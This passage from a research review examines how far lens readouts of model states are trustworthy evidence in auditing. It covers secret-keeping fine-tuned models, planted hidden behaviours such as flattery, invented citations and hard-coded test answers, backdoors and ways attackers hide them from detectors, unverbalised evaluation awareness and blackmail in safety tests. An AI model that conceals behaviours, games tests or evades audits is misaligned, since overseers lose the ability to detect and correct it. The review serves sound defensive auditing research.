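The study also reports the share of tokens for which the tuned lens is first correct at each layer. These shares add up to 46.9%, but only 39.0% of tokens are correct at the last layer, so the tuned lens was right at some earlier layer and wrong at the last for about 8% of tokens. Some of these must be correct by chance. When correct answers appear and then disappear, as in the studies of letter counting, their frequency should be compared with this sort of base rate before anyone concludes that the model had computed them.

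Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. They took the state at the answer position from a question about sentiment, where the options were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer during a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

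This shows that the answer position takes on the format of the answer partway through the network. The tuned lens predicted the depth of the change well in three of the models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked highly although it was not an option. The experiment supports the idea that the model determines the set of options before choosing one, but it does not test whether the first layers guess common words.

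### Images, speech and latent reasoning

Some positions have no next word to predict. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches, encodes each one as a vector and places these vectors in the language model's stream as if they were tokens. The training loss covers only the text:

```
loss = −Σ log p_t(next token)      over text positions t
```

The states at image positions matter because text positions attend to them. But the state after the last block can't influence any other position, so the loss doesn't depend on the final state at an image position. The output head was therefore trained on none of the states there, whereas in ordinary text it was trained on the final states.

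The tuned lens did little for image readouts in *LatentLens*, even though it was trained on about 1.15 million image positions. This is partly because it learned to imitate the model's final output at those positions, and the model had never been trained to output anything useful there. The paper's own decoding method did far better than the logit lens or the tuned lens on every model, so the hidden states do contain readable content that the output head misses.

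Huang and Wang solve the missing-target problem with a version of the J-lens that measures how a small change at an image patch affects the final states at text positions, where the model does produce output. The same method works inside the image encoder, whose states aren't part of the language model's stream.

Even this lens tended to show the same tokens for every photograph, with the name of the object buried below them. They therefore subtract the average state over a set of ordinary photographs, μ_l:

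```
score(token) = w_token · Norm( J_l · (h_l − μ_l) )
```

Ignoring normalisation, suppose the part that all photographs share gives "image" a score of 8, and the part specific to one photograph gives "bicycle" a score of 3. The plain readout ranks "image" first, while subtracting the shared part puts "bicycle" first. The result shows what distinguishes this photograph from the average one, so if most of the reference photographs contained people, the lens might miss a person in this one.

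Changing these concepts inside the model also redirected its answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the concepts do seem to play a part in how the model answers.

A full-duplex speech model listens and speaks at the same time, so it must always produce output, even if it is silence. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the logit lens to one such model, PersonaPlex, while a user was talking. The middle layers showed the user's likely next words. After the user said "explain their", these layers showed "own" and "pro", and the user went on to say "pros and cons". The final layers mostly predicted the model's own output.

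How surprising this is depends on the training. A model also trained to predict the user's speech should anticipate it, and one first trained to continue written text might too. In either case, the result shows that the prediction in the middle of the network can concern a different speaker than the final prediction does.

Chang and colleagues then interrupted the model while it was talking. The probability it gave to the user's next sounds stayed low for seven or eight steps (about 0.6 seconds). When the same words came without an interruption, the probability rose almost at once. They suspected that this delay makes the model miss the first word, so they tested the model with interruptions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", which make no sense without "submarine".

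Adding a vector that pushed the states towards those typical of listening raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 45%, and the share of responses that mentioned the first word from 40% to 72%. This supports the idea that the delay does harm. The paper's printed formula for the lens leaves out the final normalisation, but that is unlikely to explain why the added vector helped.

In the third case, the model reasons in vectors that it never turns into words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a method called CODI, in which a model produces six such vectors before it answers. They trained a three-layer model on a chain of small calculations:

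```
s_1 = x_1
s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1      (remainder after division by 50)
```

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result s_2 is 13, and the answer is 16, the remainder when 13 · 5 + 1 = 66 is divided by 50. The loss doesn't train the six vectors to predict tokens, but the logit lens still gave the correct s_2 an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six. One likely reason is that the same weights also learn to write out every step in a separate training mode, which trains the output head on intermediate results.

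A value could be readable at a position where the model did not need it. Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong second input and then inserted states from a correct run. Inserting them at the marker just before the six vectors restored full accuracy. Inserting them at the first vector restored about 80%, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. From the third vector onwards, inserting them restored nothing, although s_2 was still readable there. The answer position can still attend to the earlier vectors, which hold the wrong value.

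With two or three steps, the model represented every intermediate result. With four or more, the lens could read only the last one or two. Trained probes didn't find the earlier results either, so the model probably doesn't keep them.

Liang and Pan's explanation is that it often doesn't need to. If x_t is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the next step doesn't depend on which of them came before. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplication could no longer merge different values this way unless the input was zero. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate results became hard to find or disappeared. Results from a model this small, trained on one task, are weak evidence about whether large models with latent reasoning would behave the same way.

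### What depends on the lens

Across these different models, the last few layers often replace what the middle layers showed with whatever the output requires, such as a Chinese word, a Devanagari character or silence. This is not very surprising, since the output head was trained on what the last layer produces. Readouts from earlier layers depend much more on the method. The tuned lens shows common words in the early layers where the logit lens shows rare ones, and it would be unsuitable for finding English in the middle layers while a model translates.

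The tuned lens can give better readouts than the logit lens but be a worse guide to where to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the two as ways to choose the layer where adding a vector will change the model's answer most. In Gemma 2 2B, the tuned lens greatly improved the readouts of some middle layers, raising the score at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70 on geography questions. But the logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, the logit lens led to layer 24, the best, and the tuned lens led to layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8% as much effect as at layer 24.

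## How far readouts can be trusted as evidence

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and a lens ranks "fake" near the top while the model processes the scenario. This readout directly supports only the claim that a lens can decode the token from the model's state. We would need separate tests to show that the state contains the concept and that the model uses it. The conclusion that the model behaved well because it recognised the test depends on all three claims.

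### Decoding, containing and using

A high rank on a single prompt can be luck, especially if the researcher searched many layers, positions and words to find it. Held-out decoding guards against this by choosing the layer, position and words on one set of prompts and scoring them on a new set. The score is often the AUC, also called the AUROC, which was used in the tuned lens's prompt-injection tests.

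A lens can pass this test even if the state doesn't contain the concept. It may favour certain tokens whatever the text, or respond to a particular word in the prompt. If "fake" reaches the top ten on 60% of staged scenarios and 55% of real ones, the readout provides very little evidence about whether the model can tell them apart. A good control uses pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, so that only the concept differs.

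Even if the state contains the concept, the model may not use it, so ablation or patching is needed to test whether it does. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that activation oracles could sometimes identify a planted behaviour from states on unrelated prompts, even though the models showed the behaviour in only 0.14% of their answers to such prompts on average.

### When removing a direction also removes the word

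An ablation can change a model's behaviour without showing that the model had silently used the concept. By construction, the J-lens vector v for "fake" is a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Removing it from a state h means subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

```
h_new = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) · v
```

With v = (1, 2) and h = (3, 4), the product v · h is 11, and subtracting 2.2v from h gives (0.8, −0.4). The product of v and this new state is zero, so the state no longer pushes the model towards the word "fake", at least through the average effect that the lens measures. We would expect the model to output "fake" less often, whatever else the direction does.

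This is a problem when the model writes text before it acts. Suppose it writes "this looks fake" in half of its runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its overall misbehavior rate is 5%. If the ablation only stops the model from writing that sentence, the rate may double to 10%. The experiment would then have measured the effect of the written sentence, not of silent recognition.

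*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports ablations of this kind. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts during safety tests, and removing their directions sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. Nanda raises the objection above in his review, but he still expects some real effect because the model had not resorted to blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

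A simple control leaves the states unchanged and blocks the words from the output by giving them very low logits. If the behaviour changes just as much, the ablation provides no additional evidence. Another option is to measure an answer that is not one of the altered words, such as the number of legs after swapping "spider" for "ant".

An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret too. The removed direction may cover only part of the concept, or later components may compensate through self-repair.

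### Secrets and planted behaviours

Researchers can check whether a readout is correct if they trained the knowledge into the model themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to act on a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to most people. The third answers questions as if it knew the user's gender.

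A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. On ordinary prompts, showing it the top logit lens tokens from a middle layer improved its guesses in most settings. Tokens from the original model, which had not learned the secret, did not help or made the guesses worse, except on Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. This control makes it unlikely that the tokens helped only by describing the topic of the conversation.

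The lens was less useful when the prompts asked for the secret directly. It still helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but no method worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the state may not contain it at that moment. The auditor did better by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it. Such methods need no access to internal states, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

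The training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers had not mixed unrelated chat into the data for the secret-word and gender models, which left such strong traces that internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word. For the later models, they used ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had described the logit lens and sparse autoencoders as effective at finding a secret word, but presented this as a proof of concept.

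Real auditors usually don't know what kind of secret to expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They varied the training to produce 56 models and taught them all not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

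The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue. The logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target model. It covered one layer on 50 generic prompts and returned only positions where the readout differed enough from the final prediction.

This result doesn't show that the states lacked the information. The planted behaviours may have been inactive on generic prompts, and the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, for a model that cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

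Internal tools helped in some cases. On one set of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But 15 runs succeeded with a tool that generated many partial replies for the model to complete. On the models whose training explicitly penalised confessions, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

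### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its states from those of the fine-tuned version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a method for this, called the Activation Difference Lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method averages the difference over many ordinary texts at each of the first five positions, p:

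```
d_l(p) = average over texts of [ h_l(p), fine-tuned − h_l(p), original ]
```

The output head or a Patchscope then turns the difference into tokens.

In the toy model, suppose fine-tuning changes the average state from (3, 4) to (3.5, 4). The output head ranks "London" first for both states, so comparing the top tokens doesn't reveal the change. Applying the output head to the difference, (0.5, 0), gives "Paris" 77%. But normalisation removes the length of the difference, so a tiny accidental change can give an equally confident readout.

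The traces appear even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent that compared states in this way identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The 2025 study also found that mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how far such results depend on the way researchers build their models. It used seven training methods to produce 61 small models, each with one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a behaviour might be easier to detect in some models simply because it was stronger.

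Even so, the detection scores varied widely. No training method was consistently easy or hard to detect across behaviours, although planting the behaviour during the model's normal preference training often made it harder to detect. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the added data clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

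The researchers then used these models as teachers for new ones with a different architecture. The new models showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. One possible reason is that direct training uses text with an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. The new models learned from their teachers' ordinary answers instead.

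For the logit lens and the J-lens, the researchers measured how much probability went to relevant words among the top 100 tokens. To find the noise level, they also scored each model for the other models' behaviours, for example by looking for submarine words in a model trained to prefer Italian food. The logit lens often failed to exceed that level. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But success on one planted behaviour, trained in one way, is weak evidence that a method works in general.

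Controls also changed the conclusions about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues got good results decoding weight changes in models with backdoors with the J++-lens, but they chose the relevant words in advance, which a real auditor could not do.

Each model with a backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Without these controls, two results would have looked like detections. In one, words associated with refusal appeared in the readout of a model with a backdoor for harmful requests. In the other, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger highly, but did the same in the control model. The method had found something the model learned to read during fine-tuning, which is not enough to identify a backdoor.

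An attacker can also hide a backdoor from some of these methods. When the researchers penalised a model for differing from the original on ordinary prompts, the relevant words ranked much lower in the readouts based on states and outputs, but the J++-lens readout of the weights was mostly unaffected.

However, an attacker can hide changes from the weight-based methods by reordering the neurons in an MLP. Suppose two neurons have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the neurons along with all their connections leaves the MLP's output unchanged, but comparing the old and new weights position by position gives differences of (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Across thousands of neurons, such differences can obscure the ones caused by the backdoor. None of the methods withstood both kinds of attack.

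### Evaluation awareness and silent hints

Researchers can't easily check whether a readout has detected evaluation awareness, because they don't know whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Asking the model changes the prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a model to give a visible sign. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that add "§" to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign.

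The sign depended strongly on the system prompt. When the prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark in that test. Otherwise, it mostly tracked how much a question looked like a test item. It did not track suspicions about why the user was asking, and those suspicions may matter more in safety tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier states. For the J-lens, they scored words about evaluation and averaged over layers 24 to 58. In some versions, they also subtracted the score for words about deployment. The table shows AUCs at the position just before the model starts reasoning.

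| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's words | J-lens, extended list | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The extended list has the highest median, 0.717, but this is probably too high because it was the best of 22 J-lens scores at the best of 11 positions. Anthropic's words did little better than guessing. On the Triggers prompts, no method in the table was clearly better than chance.

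Another problem with the BBH results is that every prompt in that benchmark begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A method could therefore score well by detecting which of the two words came first.

Some of the low scores may be due to timing, because the model might recognise the test only after it starts reasoning, although the J-lens had no better median at any later position. The training may also have weakened the readouts, since it discouraged the words that the lens was being used to find.

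A reader described a related test in a forum comment, which deserves less weight than a paper. The commenter used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. On new data, the lens reached an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word counts, weighted by how rare each word is. The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as the criterion for success.

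The commenter also ran a control that removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. The commenter described the resulting AUC of 0.591 as chance, but the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5. Some of the original score may therefore have come from the questions themselves, for example if the model was more likely to follow hints on certain topics.

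Detection is also harder when the hidden behaviour is rare. Suppose a readout flags 60% of cases with the behaviour and 5% of cases without it. If half of all cases have the behaviour, 92% of the flags are correct. If only 1% do, the figure drops to 11%.

### What an empty readout can support

The readout in that example also misses 40% of the cases it should flag. If the behaviour has a 50% chance of being present, an empty readout lowers that chance only to 30%. An empty readout is stronger evidence of absence if the lens has been shown to work on the same kind of prompt, as a 2026 study of false facts illustrates.

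In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a model that believes any statement inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in the tag before its document. They then measured how often the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts.

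A model could also produce such answers by playing along. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used the J-lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong", in English and Chinese, appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared no more strongly for false facts than for true ones.

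The result from the original model is a positive control. It shows that the lens can pick up signs of falsity in this kind of prompt, so the empty readout isn't simply due to a bad choice of words or layers. The original model would not normally go along with a false fact, but the researchers had it process answers written by the fine-tuned model. "Wrong" might have appeared just because the original model would not have written those answers itself. The researchers found similar results when the models only read the prompt, which makes this explanation less likely.

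The control still doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model believes the facts. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents falsity, but the lens was fitted to the original model. There is also some evidence that training weakened the signal in general, since the fine-tuned model's readout was lower than the original's even for false statements outside the tag, though it fell close to zero only for statements inside it.

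The model's behaviour also suggests that it believed the false facts less firmly than the readout implies. When users challenged its answers, it gave up the false facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. The empty readout therefore shows only that this lens detected no sign of disbelief where it had detected one in the original model.

In a further experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. They warn that training against one of their own measures makes that measure harder to trust. The J-lens may also be harder to trust after this training, because it detects what a model is inclined to say, which the training changed.

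### A checking procedure

1. **Fix the choices first.** Choose the words, layer and position before scoring, and use new prompts for the test. The evaluation-awareness score of 0.717 was the best of many combinations.
2. **Test matched prompts without the concept.** On BBH, the first word of the prompt was enough to predict the sign. The hint detector scored above 0.5 even when there were no hints.
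3. **Use a control model.** If the model has been fine-tuned, compare it with one trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. This exposed two apparent backdoor detections as false.
4. **Compare the readout with methods that use only text.** Word counts came close to the J-lens at detecting hints, and completing partial replies worked better than the logit lens at revealing secrets.
5. **Test use separately from decoding.** Change the state and measure something other than the concept's own word. Then forbid that word in the output, to check whether its absence alone explains the effect of an ablation.
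6. **Check that the lens can find the concept.** Before treating an empty readout as evidence of absence, test the lens on the same model in a situation where the model needs the concept. A model can refuse to reveal a secret word without retrieving it, and a positive control in the original model may not hold after fine-tuning.
7. **Repeat the test on models trained in other ways.** In *The Model Organism Lottery*, equally strong behaviours were easy to detect after some kinds of training and nearly undetectable after others.
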